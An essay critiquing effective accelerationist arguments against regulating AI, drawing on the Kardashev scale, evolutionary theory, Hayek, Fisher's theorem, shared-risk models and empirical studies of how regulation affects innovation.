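Followers of e/acc often talk about climbing the Kardashev scale. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed it in 1964 to help in the search for radio signals from other civilisations. He sorted civilisations by how much energy they could use, since a more powerful transmitter is easier to detect from far away. The astronomer Carl Sagan later turned the three types into a continuous scale:

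*K* = (log₁₀ *P* − 6) / 10

Here *P* is the power a civilisation uses, in watts. Humanity used about 2 × 10¹³ watts in 2020, which gives 0.73. The last column of the table shows how long humanity would take to reach each type if its energy use grew by 2.3 per cent a year, or about tenfold every century.

| Type | Power in watts | Roughly equal to | Years from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 10¹⁶ | A sizeable share of the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 270 |
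| II | 10²⁶ | The output of a star | 1,290 |
| III | 10³⁶ | The output of a galaxy | 2,300 |

The last figure is impossible because the Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, and nothing can cross it in 2,300 years. Even a civilisation that wanted only more energy would have to give up steady exponential growth long before it reached Type III.

Energy use is also a bad measure of intelligence. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, a hundredth of what an electric kettle uses. Computers became more powerful largely because each calculation needed less energy. For most of the second half of the twentieth century, the number of calculations a computer could do per unit of electricity doubled about every year and a half. Two civilisations with the same *K* could therefore differ enormously in how much thinking they did.

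A very advanced civilisation might even choose to use almost no energy for now, which would give it one of the lowest scores on Kardashev's scale. The least energy needed to erase one bit of information is proportional to temperature, and the universe is cooling. In 2017 Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković suggested that a civilisation that wanted to compute as much as possible might save its energy and sleep until the universe was colder, when the same energy could allow up to 10³⁰ times as many calculations. Other physicists have disputed that waiting would help so much.

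Energy use is a better indicator of welfare, but only up to a point. In poor countries, electricity and fuel greatly improve health, and several hundred million people still have no electricity at home. Among rich countries the connection is weak. The average American uses about twice as much energy as the average Japanese person and dies about five years younger. A commenter on the LessWrong critique compares praising a civilisation for its energy use to judging programmers by how many lines of code they write, although needing more lines is a drawback. Kardashev's scale counts a watt the same whether it lights a hospital or heats an empty building.

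## Firms, states and markets as "meta-organisms"

Effective accelerationists think of companies and countries as something close to living things. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Verdon and bayeslord call them meta-organisms, meaning organisations of many agents "forming an emergent whole". An emergent whole can do things that none of its members can do alone. An airline, for example, flies thousands of people across an ocean every day, which no single pilot, mechanic or clerk could do. Verdon and bayeslord call civilisation the "meta-meta-organism" because it consists of many such wholes. They base their claim that capitalism is "a form of intelligence" on this view.

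This claim does not depend on thermodynamics or on Land's stronger thesis that capitalism and artificial intelligence are one process. Even if physics does not favour intelligence, a market economy might still adapt and solve problems as an organism does.

### Spencer, ant colonies and group agents

The English philosopher Herbert Spencer, in *The Social Organism* (1860), endorsed an old saying that constitutions "are not made, but grow". He thought that societies, like organisms, grow, become more complex as they do so, and outlive their parts, which depend on each other more and more.

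Spencer argued in *Illustrations of Universal Progress* that an animal's parts rightly serve the whole because the whole can be happy or miserable, whereas a society has "no corporate consciousness" and each of its members keeps his own. His idea of an organism was also looser than ours. Elwick's *Herbert Spencer and the Disunity of the Social Organism* explains that Spencer had learned about invertebrates that looked more like colonies of cooperating parts than single animals. Verdon and bayeslord keep the comparison but judge the whole by its growth. Whether a group's good can outweigh the good of its members is a separate moral question.

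Biologists call insect colonies "superorganisms". In most ant species the workers rarely or never reproduce, so their genes reach the next generation mainly through the queen's offspring, much as a liver cell's genes do through eggs or sperm. In *The Units of Selection*, Richard Lewontin (1970) warned against taking this comparison too far, since workers are not genetically identical to their queen and some colonies have several queens. A firm is a much looser union than a colony, because its employees have children and can leave to work for a competitor.

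In *Group agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that companies, churches and states can be real agents. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) lists their three conditions for agency, which are beliefs, desires or preferences, and a capacity to process these and act on them. The last condition is surprisingly hard for groups to meet. Suppose three directors will buy another company only if it is sound and the price is fair.

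| | Is the company sound? | Is the price fair? | Buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every director is consistent, but one majority believes the company is sound, another believes it is fairly priced, and a third refuses to buy it. The board can avoid this inconsistency by voting only on the first two questions and letting those answers determine the decision. It would then buy the company although two of its three members oppose the purchase, so its view is not the sum of theirs. List and Pettit mean only this. Townsend explains that Pettit rejects what he calls "animation theory", the idea that some higher force brings a group to life.

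Firms and states can be agents in List and Pettit's sense because boards and cabinets have procedures for keeping their decisions consistent. A market, or civilisation as a whole, has no such procedures and so cannot be an agent in this sense. For example, the same economy pays some people to sell cigarettes and others to treat lung cancer, and nobody has to reconcile the two.

### From competition to intelligence

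Verdon and bayeslord could accept this and say that intelligence does not require an agent with beliefs. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Firms, states and other groups compete for resources.
2. Resources flow to the groups that are useful to civilisation.
3. Civilisation therefore keeps changing its own make-up so as to find and use more of what its environment offers.
4. A system that does this is intelligent.

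The argument depends mostly on its second step, which could be true for two different reasons. Firms might learn from prices what other people need and adjust, or useful firms might replace useless ones, as fitter animals replace less fit ones. A market in which firms adjust well could still be bad at replacing useless firms.

### How prices carry knowledge

Hayek (1945) gave the classic account of the first process in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He argued that the knowledge an economy needs never exists in one place. Much of it concerns particular circumstances, which change daily. One person knows of a machine that stands idle on Thursdays, and a shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty. Statisticians have to lump different cases together, so they lose the details that matter for a particular decision.

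Hayek uses tin to explain how the price system works. If a mine closes or somebody finds a new use for the metal, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. A can maker who could manage with a thinner coating then has a reason to use one, while a manufacturer with no substitute keeps buying at the higher price. Makers of substitutes and their suppliers see more demand. Tens of thousands of people end up saving tin, although hardly any of them know why it is scarce. Hayek called the price system "a system of telecommunications" and said this was more than a metaphor.

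Hayek's account of the price system is the best support for calling capitalism intelligent. No participant has all the information, yet the result resembles what a single mind with all of it might have chosen. Hayek conceded that the system works less well when prices are rigid, and that experts may be best placed to judge scientific knowledge.

But he was describing how people pursue their own ends. He saw the economic problem as how to make the best use of resources "for ends whose relative importance only these individuals know". Civilisation has no ends of its own in this account. He valued the freedom a market society gives people to choose their occupations, and he suggested that without the price system humanity might have developed something like the "state" of the termites. He also blamed many errors in economics on habits of thought carried over from the study of nature. His immediate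 target was the use of mathematics by economists who took the relevant facts as given, but a theory that derives markets from thermodynamics is open to the same suspicion.

Prices also reflect only what people can pay for. A diabetic with no money adds nothing to the demand for insulin, however badly he needs it. If a market is a mind, it has little information about the needs of people who are poor.

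### Lewontin's three conditions

The second process is natural selection. According to Lewontin, it requires that the members of a population differ from each other, that their differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and that offspring resemble their parents in this respect. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory.

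The conditions are very general. Lewontin applied them to molecules, cells and whole species, and he accepted culture as a means of inheritance. They do not require competition for anything scarce. If one strain of bacteria divides every 20 minutes and another every 30, and both have unlimited food, the ratio of the first to the second grows 32-fold in five hours. But groups can also compete fiercely without evolving, if nothing passes on the winners' qualities.

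| | Do they differ? | Does it affect survival and reproduction? | Do offspring resemble parents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant colonies | Yes | Yes | Yes, mainly through genes |
| Firms | Yes, greatly | Survival yes, but few firms have offspring | Partly, through habits and spin-offs |
| States | Yes | Seldom, because few states die | Partly, through copied institutions |
| The world economy | There is only one | No | It has no offspring |

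An ant colony reproduces by sending out young queens, who found new colonies. The biologist Deborah Gordon followed a population of harvester ants in the American desert for decades. Colonies that sent out fewer foragers in dry conditions tended to have more daughter colonies, and the daughters showed similar restraint. Ants lose water while foraging, so colonies that left some food uncollected tended to do better.

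Firms differ in productivity. *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella et al., 2015) estimates that a British manufacturer one standard deviation above its industry's average produces more than three times as much per worker as one equally far below it. But a successful firm usually grows instead of reproducing, and it can change completely during its lifetime, often by copying a competitor. The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter suggested in 1982 that a firm's routines act like genes, because they persist as staff come and go. Spin-offs provide some evidence of inheritance between firms. Steven Klepper found that in the early American car industry, companies founded by former employees of leading carmakers tended to outlast other newcomers.

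States fit the theory badly. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal found that nearly a third of the states that had existed at some time since 1816 had died, most of them violently, but that conquest rarely destroyed states after 1945. States between two rival powers were in the most danger. Bad government alone does not explain why Poland's neighbours divided it up in the eighteenth century, and a country cannot pass on a better location to its descendants.

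The world economy fails the test altogether because it has no rivals, so selection cannot have shaped it as a whole. The biologist Richard Dawkins made the same objection to the Gaia hypothesis, which treats the Earth as a self-regulating organism. He argued that natural selection could have produced such an organism only from a population of competing planets. Verdon and bayeslord could reply that several civilisations, such as Rome and Han China, once existed side by side, but there were never many of them, and trade has since joined their successors into one economy.

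A better reply is that a single whole can adapt through selection among its parts. Lewontin describes a theory that immunity works this way. The body contains thousands of kinds of immune cell, each of which makes its own antibody, and an infection causes the matching kind to multiply. The body then copes better with that infection, although it has not competed with any other body. Capitalism might improve civilisation in the same way. But immune systems work as well as they do because, over hundreds of millions of years, animals with worse ones died. Bankruptcy law and the limited company have no such history, so people have to judge for themselves whether the rules of competition produce good results.

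### How well markets pick winners

Economists can measure selection among firms. An industry's productivity is the average of its firms' productivity, weighted by their size:

*P* = *s*₁*p*₁ + *s*₂*p*₂ + ...

Here *s* is a firm's share of the industry and *p* its productivity. Suppose two firms are of equal size, one producing 10 units per worker and the other 20, so that average productivity *P* is 15. *P* can rise to 18 without selection if both firms improve by 3 units, or through selection if neither improves but workers move to the more productive firm until it employs 80 per cent of them.

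*Aggregate Productivity Growth* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan, 2001) applies this idea to census records of American manufacturing plants. Between 1977 and 1987, the combined productivity of labour, capital and materials rose by about 10 per cent in the average industry. The paper divides up this increase in two ways, one using each plant's share of output at the start of the period and the other using the average of its starting and ending shares.

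| Share of productivity growth | Starting shares | Average shares |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement within plants | 48% | 65% |
| Shifts between surviving plants | −8% | 10% |
| Combined effect of changes in productivity and share | 34% | Included in the rows above |
| New plants replacing closed ones | 26% | 25% |

The figure in the last row is the most reliable because it barely changes with the method. New plants were more productive than those that closed, and their arrival accounted for about a quarter of the growth. The results for surviving plants are less certain. Foster and colleagues prefer the first method in principle, but the second is less sensitive to errors in the data. Under the second method, the share of growth from improvement within plants also varied with the business cycle, from about half in bad years to about 80 per cent in good ones.

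Selection can be much stronger elsewhere. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan, in *The Link Between Aggregate and Micro Productivity Growth*, found that nearly all the productivity growth in American retailing during the 1990s came from better new shops displacing weak ones. Much of this selection happened inside firms, however, for example when a chain's head office decided to open a large modern store and close an old one.

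Dosi and his colleagues studied 36,144 manufacturing firms in France, Germany, Britain and the United States between 2000 and 2007. They looked only at firms that stayed in business, because their data did not identify births and deaths. In the median industry, shifts of workers between firms accounted for 10 per cent of productivity growth in France, 9 per cent in the United States, 6 per cent in Britain and −1 per cent in Germany, where workers moved, on balance, towards less productive firms. Selection was not noticeably stronger in Britain and the United States, whose markets are supposedly freer, than in France.

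Dosi and colleagues also found that productivity explained between 14 and 19 per cent of the variation in firms' sales growth, and that almost all of this came from changes in productivity. Firms that were improving tended to grow, but firms that were already efficient had hardly any advantage. Secchi and colleagues (2010), in *Corporate performances and market selection*, had found something similar in Italy and France, where more productive firms earned higher profits but did not grow much faster.

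Markets weed out weak producers, mainly when businesses open and close, but they are slow to shift resources among the survivors. Much of the improvement happens inside firms, where managers plan and give orders. An accelerationist can reply that managers improve their firms because they are afraid of failing. This is probably true to some extent, but measurements of where productivity rose would not show why it rose.

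### Useful to whom?

Productivity is still not the same as usefulness to civilisation, and firms survive by making a profit, not by being productive as such. *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (2008), by Foster, Haltiwanger and Chad Syverson, separates productivity from profitability in industries where both prices and physical quantities are known. Both efficiency and strong demand for their products helped plants survive.

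Either kind of success can leave other people worse off. From the 1920s onwards, oil companies added lead to petrol to stop engines from knocking. Drivers got smoother engines and the companies made money, while the lead in exhaust fumes lowered the intelligence of children who had no part in the sale. Resources flowed to leaded petrol for decades, and the last country stopped selling it for cars only in 2021. Foster and colleagues note a less dramatic version of the problem, in which an innovator counts the customers he takes from a competitor as a gain, although for society as a whole that part of the gain is only a transfer.

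Verdon and bayeslord do not define "utility". If the word means whatever attracts resources, the second step of their argument is true by definition and does not show whether leaded petrol was good for anyone. If it means real benefit to civilisation, the step is sometimes false.

Cancer illustrates this well because it is also a case of selection. Lewontin points out that wounds heal and tumours grow in the same way at first, with some cells dividing faster than others. The cells slow down again once a wound has healed, but in a tumour this control has failed, so they go on multiplying and crowd out normal cells. Anyone who judged cells by the resources they attract would rate tumour cells very highly until the patient died.

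Lewontin's other examples do not depend on such a breakdown. When plant-eating animals compete for food, selection favours those that gather it fastest, even if they waste much of it. In the extreme case, their descendants strip the vegetation and starve. He compares this to a run on a bank, in which each depositor sensibly withdraws his money and together they ruin the bank.

### When competition between wholes helps

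An accelerationist can answer that competition between wholes selects against harmful parts. The body with the tumour dies, the company full of embezzlers goes bankrupt, and the country that indulges its monopolists falls behind its neighbours. This does happen, and Lewontin gives an example.

The myxoma virus killed more than 99 per cent of infected rabbits when Australians first used it to control them. Within a single rabbit, a milder virus has no advantage. But mosquitoes carry the virus from one rabbit to the next, and they do not bite dead rabbits, so a strain that kills its host quickly has little time to spread. Over the following years the virus became milder. The viruses in each rabbit were in effect a small population, and the most destructive populations died out first.

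Lewontin thought cases like this were fairly common. But he expected selection between groups to be weaker than selection between individuals nearly everywhere, because groups usually live much longer than their members. Group selection works best when groups form and die about as quickly as individuals do, and when new groups closely resemble the old ones. Even then, it may only limit a harmful gene, not eliminate it. Some wild mice carry a gene that gets into about 85 per cent of the sperm of males with one copy but sterilises males with two. Small groups with only sterile males die out, which removes copies of the gene, but mutation and migration keep bringing it back.

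The reply is therefore fairly strong for a harmful department inside a firm, since about half of new firms fail within five years, but much weaker for a harmful firm inside a state. Suppose a damaging practice lets firms grow 5 per cent a year faster than their competitors, and the firms using it start with 1 per cent of an industry. They will have half of the industry after about 94 years. Few states collapse that quickly, and hardly any collapse because of one industry. A government may notice that a neighbour does better and copy its laws, but then people have corrected the fault deliberately, not through the collapse of their state.

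In the *Notes*, Verdon and bayeslord propose an archipelago of small, competing "network states", an idea they take from the investor Balaji Srinivasan. These communities would form online and then acquire territory. If they were small and failed often, they would meet Lewontin's conditions much better than today's states do. But they would also make it easier for a harmful company to move on after ruining its host. Lewontin expected that introducing a rabbit flea to Australia would stop the myxoma virus from becoming milder, because the flea could carry the virus away from a dead rabbit. An archipelago also wouldn't help with harms that reach every state at once, such as climate change, because there is no second civilisation to take over if this one fails.

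## Regulation as the suppression of variance

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* gives two general reasons for leaving AI largely unregulated. The first, the charge of variance suppression, is that central control removes the variety that adaptation depends on. The second is that officials cannot steer an economy, because it is chaotic and they see only part of it. Verdon and bayeslord treat these as one argument, but they are separate, since how much officials know does not determine whether they make firms alike.

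### Fisher's theorem

The case for variety rests on a theorem Ronald Fisher published in 1930. He called it the fundamental theorem of natural selection and compared it to the second law of thermodynamics. According to the theorem, selection raises a population's average fitness at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. Fitness here means how fast a type multiplies, and variance is the average squared distance from the mean.

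Suppose three technologies are equally common and have fitnesses of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, so that in each round the use of the worst shrinks by a fifth and the use of the best grows by a fifth. The average fitness is 1.0. After one round the three have shares of about 27, 33 and 40 per cent, and the average has risen to 1.027. The gain of 0.027 equals the variance, (0.04 + 0 + 0.04) / 3. (When the average is not 1, one divides the variance by it.)

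Now suppose the fitnesses are 0.95, 1.0 and 1.05. The differences are a quarter as large, but the gain falls to 0.0017 and selection is only a sixteenth as fast, because variance depends on the squares of the differences. This is the best point in Verdon and bayeslord's favour, since a rule that makes competing products only somewhat more alike could slow improvement a great deal.

Selection acts only on differences in fitness, however. The *Notes* recommend variety "in all variables", but if ten colours of the same phone sell equally well, selection cannot favour any of them. Selection also reduces variance. After ten rounds of the first example, the best technology has 85 per cent of the market and the variance has fallen to a quarter of what it was. Once that technology has the whole market, improvement stops until somebody invents something new. An unregulated market can therefore suppress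 variance too, and it needs a steady supply of newcomers to offset the loss.

A ban can even help. If a regulator bans the 0.8 technology at the start, the variance drops from 0.027 to 0.01, but the average rises immediately to 1.1 and stays ahead of the unregulated market in every later round. If the regulator bans the 1.2 technology by mistake, the variance also drops to 0.01, but the average falls to 0.9 and can never rise above 1.0. Since both bans remove the same amount of variance, whether a ban helps depends on whether the regulator can tell a bad technology from a good one. The argument from variety therefore depends on the argument about knowledge.

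### What Fisher left out

For about forty years, most biologists thought Fisher had claimed that the average fitness of a species always rises, and many of them believed he was wrong. Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, showed that he had claimed something much narrower. Price split the change in average fitness into two parts:

total change = change due to selection + change due to the environment

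Fisher's theorem covers only the change in average fitness due to selection, and it counts only the heritable variance that parents pass on dependably because its effects add up gene by gene. Fisher assigned everything else to the environment, including the weather, crowding, competing species and genes' effects on one another. He expected the environment to get worse most of the time, partly because a successful species crowds itself. What counts as fit also keeps changing, so a population may always be adapting to conditions that have just passed. Price concluded that average fitness is about as likely to fall as to rise. He thought the theorem was correct but less important than Fisher had believed.

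Frank and Slatkin (1992), in *Fisher's Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, explain the difference with a puzzle about birds. In many species, clutch size is partly heritable and birds that lay more eggs seem to do better, yet clutches do not get larger over the generations. One explanation is that aggressive birds win larger territories, which feed more chicks, while the total amount of land stays the same.

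In an invented example, half the birds are meek and lay 2 eggs each, and the other half are three times as aggressive, hold three times as much land and lay 6. The average is 4. In the next generation, three-quarters of the birds are aggressive. If nothing else had changed, the average would now be 5, and Fisher's theorem gives this gain of 1. But the aggressive birds now fight mostly each other for the same amount of land, so they lay 4.8 eggs each, the meek ones lay 1.6, and the average is still 4.

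Businesses often compete in this way. A trading firm that gets its orders to the exchange a thousandth of a second before its rivals makes money, so the rivals buy faster equipment. In the end they have all paid for the equipment and none is ahead. Selection has operated throughout, and Fisher's theorem applies, but customers may have gained very little.

Frank and Slatkin still find Fisher's division useful because it makes biologists think about ecology, but they say that the theorem provides "no general statement about evolutionary change". Verdon and bayeslord need such a statement, because they use the theorem to predict that a varied civilisation will progress. They could come close to one by also assuming, for example, that companies compete mainly by making better things and that imitators copy what made a company succeed. These assumptions are often true, but they come from economics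 and need evidence of their own.

### Separate gambles and shared ones

Greater variance can also be harmful. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou, 2018) discusses a gamble in which a fair coin decides whether a player's money grows by 50 per cent or shrinks by 40 per cent. The average outcome is a gain of 5 per cent a round, since (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But someone who keeps playing will win about half the time, and one win and one loss together multiply the money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5 per cent a round.

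After 100 rounds, players who started with 100 dollars have about 13,000 dollars on average, but the typical player has 52 cents, and only about one in seven has made money. *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network* (2024) explains that a few extremely lucky players account for nearly all of the average.

Peters uses this gamble in a wider, controversial attack on how economists model decisions. *In this particular battle between physicists and economists* (2020) sides with the economists. The arithmetic is not in doubt, though, and Peters and Adamou themselves point out that a person who values money by its logarithm would also reject the bet under the standard theory.

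Players can make the gamble worth taking if each tosses a separate coin and they share their money equally after every round. Two players who do this lose only about 0.2 per cent a round, three gain 1.6 per cent, and a large crowd comes close to the full 5 per cent. But if everyone's result depends on the same coin, sharing achieves nothing, because when one player loses 40 per cent, they all do.

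A market for apps resembles the crowd with separate coins. When a note-taking app fails, its developer loses some savings, its users switch to another app, and other developers learn from the mistake. Investors can back a hundred such apps, lose money on ninety and still do well. Verdon and bayeslord are right that high variance is an advantage here. But a failure that spreads to everyone resembles the single coin. If an engineered virus escapes from a laboratory, people who had nothing to do with the experiment fall ill, and the profits of a more careful laboratory can't make up for that.

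*Scales of risk and adaptive 'dread'* (McNamara, Dall and Houston, 2025) compares deaths that strike the carriers of a gene one at a time with shared catastrophes that each kill a proportion *p* of them. Even if both cause the same average number of deaths per year, the catastrophes reduce the gene's long-run growth rate −ln(1 − *p*) / *p* times as much.

| Share killed in each catastrophe | Weight compared with separate deaths |
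|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 |
| 60% | 1.53 |
| 90% | 2.56 |
| 99% | 4.65 |
| 100% | Infinite |

The weight rises because the survivors have to rebuild from a smaller base. After a loss of 60 per cent, a population must grow by 150 per cent to regain its size, and after a loss of 100 per cent it cannot recover. McNamara and colleagues think this may explain why people dread plane crashes and terrorist attacks more than the statistics seem to justify. The formula describes genes, not what people ought to value, but it shows that an accelerationist who reasons from evolution cannot treat all failures alike.

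Shared risks also give accelerationists a better argument for variety than Fisher's theorem does. McNamara and colleagues imagine travellers who can go by car, where each risks a separate crash, or take a plane that carries everyone who flies that day. If flying is ten times as safe, the gene that spreads best sends 90 per cent of its carriers by plane and 10 per cent by car. Similarly, *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* finds that a population whose members all face the same shocks survives only if some of them behave differently. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world, while computers with other operating systems kept working. If a government made every AI developer use the same safety method, a flaw in that method could affect them all.

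Variety protects people only if a failure in one place does not spread to the others. Suppose each AI project has a 1 per cent chance of a failure that spreads to everyone. With ten independent projects, the chance of at least one such failure is about 10 per cent, and with a hundred it is about 63 per cent. In that case, adding projects makes everyone less safe, however different the projects are. Supporters of e/acc may be right that AI carries no such risk, but they cannot show this with a theorem about variance.

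### What regulators can know

Verdon and bayeslord argue that officials use "low-order models", which include the direct effect of a rule and perhaps one effect that follows from it. For example, a city that caps rents may foresee that tenants will pay less, and perhaps that landlords will build less, but not how the shortage will change where people look for work. They add that information gets worse as it passes up the hierarchy, and that small errors grow because the economy is chaotic. Even a state that watched everything would fail, they say, if it relied on models simple enough for people to understand.

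Hayek had already argued that planners lack the knowledge that prices carry, and chaos makes the problem worse. One simple chaotic process starts with a number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by 1 minus itself and then by 4, and repeats. An error in the starting number roughly doubles at each step on average, so an error of one millionth ruins the forecast after about 20 steps. Measuring the starting number a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten steps.

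Chaos makes long forecasts impossible but does not rule out control. In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that small, well-timed nudges can hold a chaotic system close to a regular cycle. The controller needs to observe the system's current state and correct it often, much as a cyclist stays upright without predicting every gust of wind. An economy is far harder to control, since nobody knows its equations and people change their behaviour when they hear about a new rule. But a regulator who can observe results and revise a rule is in a better position than one who has to get it right the first time.

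Many useful rules do not require a forecast. Weather is too chaotic for anyone to predict how hard the wind will blow on a given day next year, but a building code that makes roofs withstand a severe storm still saves lives. Verdon and bayeslord's argument is strong against a ministry that tries to choose which AI products will succeed, but much weaker against a rule that a developer must be able to shut a model down.

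If the unpredictability of chaotic systems were an argument against every rule, it would also be an argument against the accelerationists' own advice. Abolishing a regulation is also an intervention in a chaotic system, and someone who thinks nobody can foresee the results of such interventions has no grounds for promising a greater civilisation. Accelerationists can reply that selection doesn't require foresight, because it works by trial and error, but this holds only if people can survive the errors.

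Accelerationists object that officials rely on models people can understand, but an official advised by a sufficiently capable AI would not be limited to such models. Accelerationists expect AI to become far more capable than people, so they should expect central planning to become easier. They could reply that machines will be unable to model complex systems too. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues along these lines, and uses the gamble with the factors 1.5 and 0.6 to show why past data may be a poor guide to the future. However, as its title suggests, this reasoning counts against a superintelligence as much as against a planner.

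They have a stronger point about mistakes in national rules. A national rule is itself a shared gamble, because if it is wrong, everyone is bound by the mistake and nobody is free to show that another approach would have worked. A government can reduce this danger by writing rules that expire unless legislators renew them, or by trying rules in a few places first. It can also repeal a bad rule, but by then some people may have died for lack of a product that the rule kept off the market.

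### Ashby's law

The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, one of the founders of cybernetics, gave a more precise account of what a regulator needs. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) he set out the law of requisite variety, which he summed up as "only variety can destroy variety". Suppose a system can face 12 different disturbances and its regulator has 3 responses. If each response turns different disturbances into different outcomes, the regulator cannot reduce the number of outcomes below 12 / 3 = 4. It would need 12 responses to hold the system to a single outcome.

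Ashby's law of requisite variety appears at first to support Verdon and bayeslord, since a ministry with a few rules faces millions of firms. It also explains why officials might suppress variety. An official with too few responses can either find more or reduce the variety they face, and reducing it, for example by making everyone fill in the same form, is often less work.

The reply is that governments can also expand their range of responses. They can employ specialists and inspectors, leave details to local authorities and courts, or require companies to run their own checks and audit those checks. Aviation authorities, for example, collect reports of near misses from pilots and airlines and change procedures as they learn. This does not require airlines to fly the same routes or charge the same fares.

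Ashby's law also applies only to differences that affect the outcome the regulator cares about. A thermostat has two responses, on and off, and can control the temperature of a room because it ignores where each air molecule goes. Similarly, a regulator who wants only to stop banks from collapsing needs far fewer responses than one who wants to set every interest rate. The law is therefore a strong argument against a planned economy but a weak one against regulation with a narrow aim.

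Certifying a general-purpose AI model in advance remains a serious problem, because the model will meet millions of situations that its testers never thought of, and a small agency can try only a few of them. This is a reason to doubt a certificate and to keep watching the model after its release.

### Rules that narrow variety and rules that widen it

Verdon and bayeslord write as if all regulation reduced variety, but some kinds increase it.

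| Kind of rule | Effect on variety | What officials must know |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to sell a product | Removes products that fail the test, and firms that cannot afford to take it | Which products are dangerous, before anyone uses them |
| Single technical standard | Narrows one feature, but may widen what people build on it | Which design is good enough |
| Antitrust law | Keeps more independent firms in the market | Whether a dominant firm is shutting out its rivals |
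| Compulsory licensing of patents | Lets more firms build on an invention | Which patents to open, and at what price |
| Liability for harm | Leaves designs free, but makes risky ones expensive | Little beforehand, though courts must later establish who caused what |

The charge that regulation suppresses variance applies most clearly to licences. If a licence requires a test that costs a million dollars, a large company can easily afford it, but a small one may go out of business, whatever the quality of its product. The charge applies less clearly to standards. Computers exchange data over the internet by nearly the same rules everywhere, which lets millions of very different websites and services reach the same users.

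Liability ought to appeal to accelerationists because each company decides for itself how to prevent harm, so the state does not have to find the best method. But a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a firm worth 1 billion dollars considers a release with a 1 per cent chance of causing 100 billion dollars of damage. The expected damage is 1 billion dollars, but the firm can lose only its own 1 billion, so its expected loss is 10 million. It would have reason to go ahead for a profit of 20 million. Compulsory insurance would reduce the gap between the expected damage and the firm's expected loss, if insurers could bear a loss that large. Liability therefore works well for the separate failures that accelerationists usually have in mind, but badly for shared ones.

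### Evidence that rules reduce innovation

The study that best fits the variety argument, *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from July 2016 to October 2019. In May 2018 the European Union began to apply the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts how companies use personal data and allows fines of up to 4 per cent of annual revenue or 20 million euros, whichever is larger. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate at which new apps appeared fell by 47.2 per cent.

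The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year or so fell almost as much as the total number of new apps, which suggests that the law did not keep out mainly bad apps. Janßen and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of predicting success. If one app in a hundred becomes popular and nobody knows in advance which it will be, halving the number of launches also halves the number of popular apps. This is what Verdon and bayeslord would predict. Using an economic model, Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run users would lose 32 per cent of the benefit they get from apps beyond what they pay for them.

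These figures are probably too high. The GDPR covers any company that handles Europeans' data, wherever it is based, so Janßen and colleagues had hardly any unaffected apps for comparison, as they acknowledge. Critics at the University of Oxford (2022) objected to the missing control group and the lack of a key variable, and concluded that the study probably overestimates how many apps the law removed. They thought other changes in the app store might explain the disappearances better. Janßen and colleagues' survey of 650 German developers provides more direct evidence. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The estimate of lost benefit also leaves out the value of privacy, which the law was meant to protect. Apps did become less intrusive, although they had already been moving in that direction.

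French labour law requires a company with 50 employees to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties that don't apply to a company with 49. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The impact of regulation on innovation*, studied 182,347 firms between 1994 and 2007. In general, larger French firms are more likely to hold a patent, but the proportion that do dips sharply just below 50 employees.

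Firms near the line might differ in other ways, so Aghion and colleagues also looked at what firms did when demand rose in the foreign markets they already sold to. Most patented more. Firms just below 50 employees responded much less, apparently because they did not want to grow past the line. Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules act like a 2.6 per cent tax on profits and reduce economy-wide innovation by 5.7 per cent, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 per cent. Their model treats the rules only as a cost and does not count what employees may gain from a safety committee.

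One part of the result counts against the variance argument, because the rules reduced only patents for small improvements and had no measurable effect on radical ones. Aghion and colleagues suggest that a breakthrough is enough to make a firm grow past the size at which the rules apply, but a small gain is not. If so, the French rules reduced the amount of innovation but, if anything, made what remained more radical on average.

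American AI laws are too recent for studies like these, which need several years of data. But the French result suggests that if Congress passes the FRONTIER Act and its computing threshold discourages growth in the same way, an unusual number of models should appear just below the threshold.

### Evidence that rules can increase it

For most of the twentieth century, the Bell System ran nearly all of America's telephone network, made its own equipment and owned Bell Labs, where researchers invented the transistor and the solar cell. In 1949 the government sued to break it up for shutting competitors out of the equipment market. The Department of Defense lobbied against the breakup, and in 1956 Bell and the government settled. The company stayed intact, but it had to license all its existing patents free of charge and keep out of every industry except telecommunications.

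The settlement opened 7,820 patents, or 1.3 per cent of all those in force in the United States. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) measured how often other companies' later patents cited these patents. Such citations rose by 17 per cent over the next five years. Start-ups and individual inventors cited Bell's patents 32 per cent more, and large, old companies only about 6 per cent more. In the 2020 version of the study, Watzinger and colleagues compared Bell's patents with exactly matched patents that Bell did not own, and found a lasting increase in innovation.

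Here a government order brought in more competitors, and smaller ones, which is the kind of variety that Verdon and bayeslord want. They could answer that a patent is itself a monopoly granted by the state, so the order merely undid an earlier restriction. This is partly true, but leaving the market alone would have left the patents in force, and the order also restricted Bell directly by barring it from other industries.

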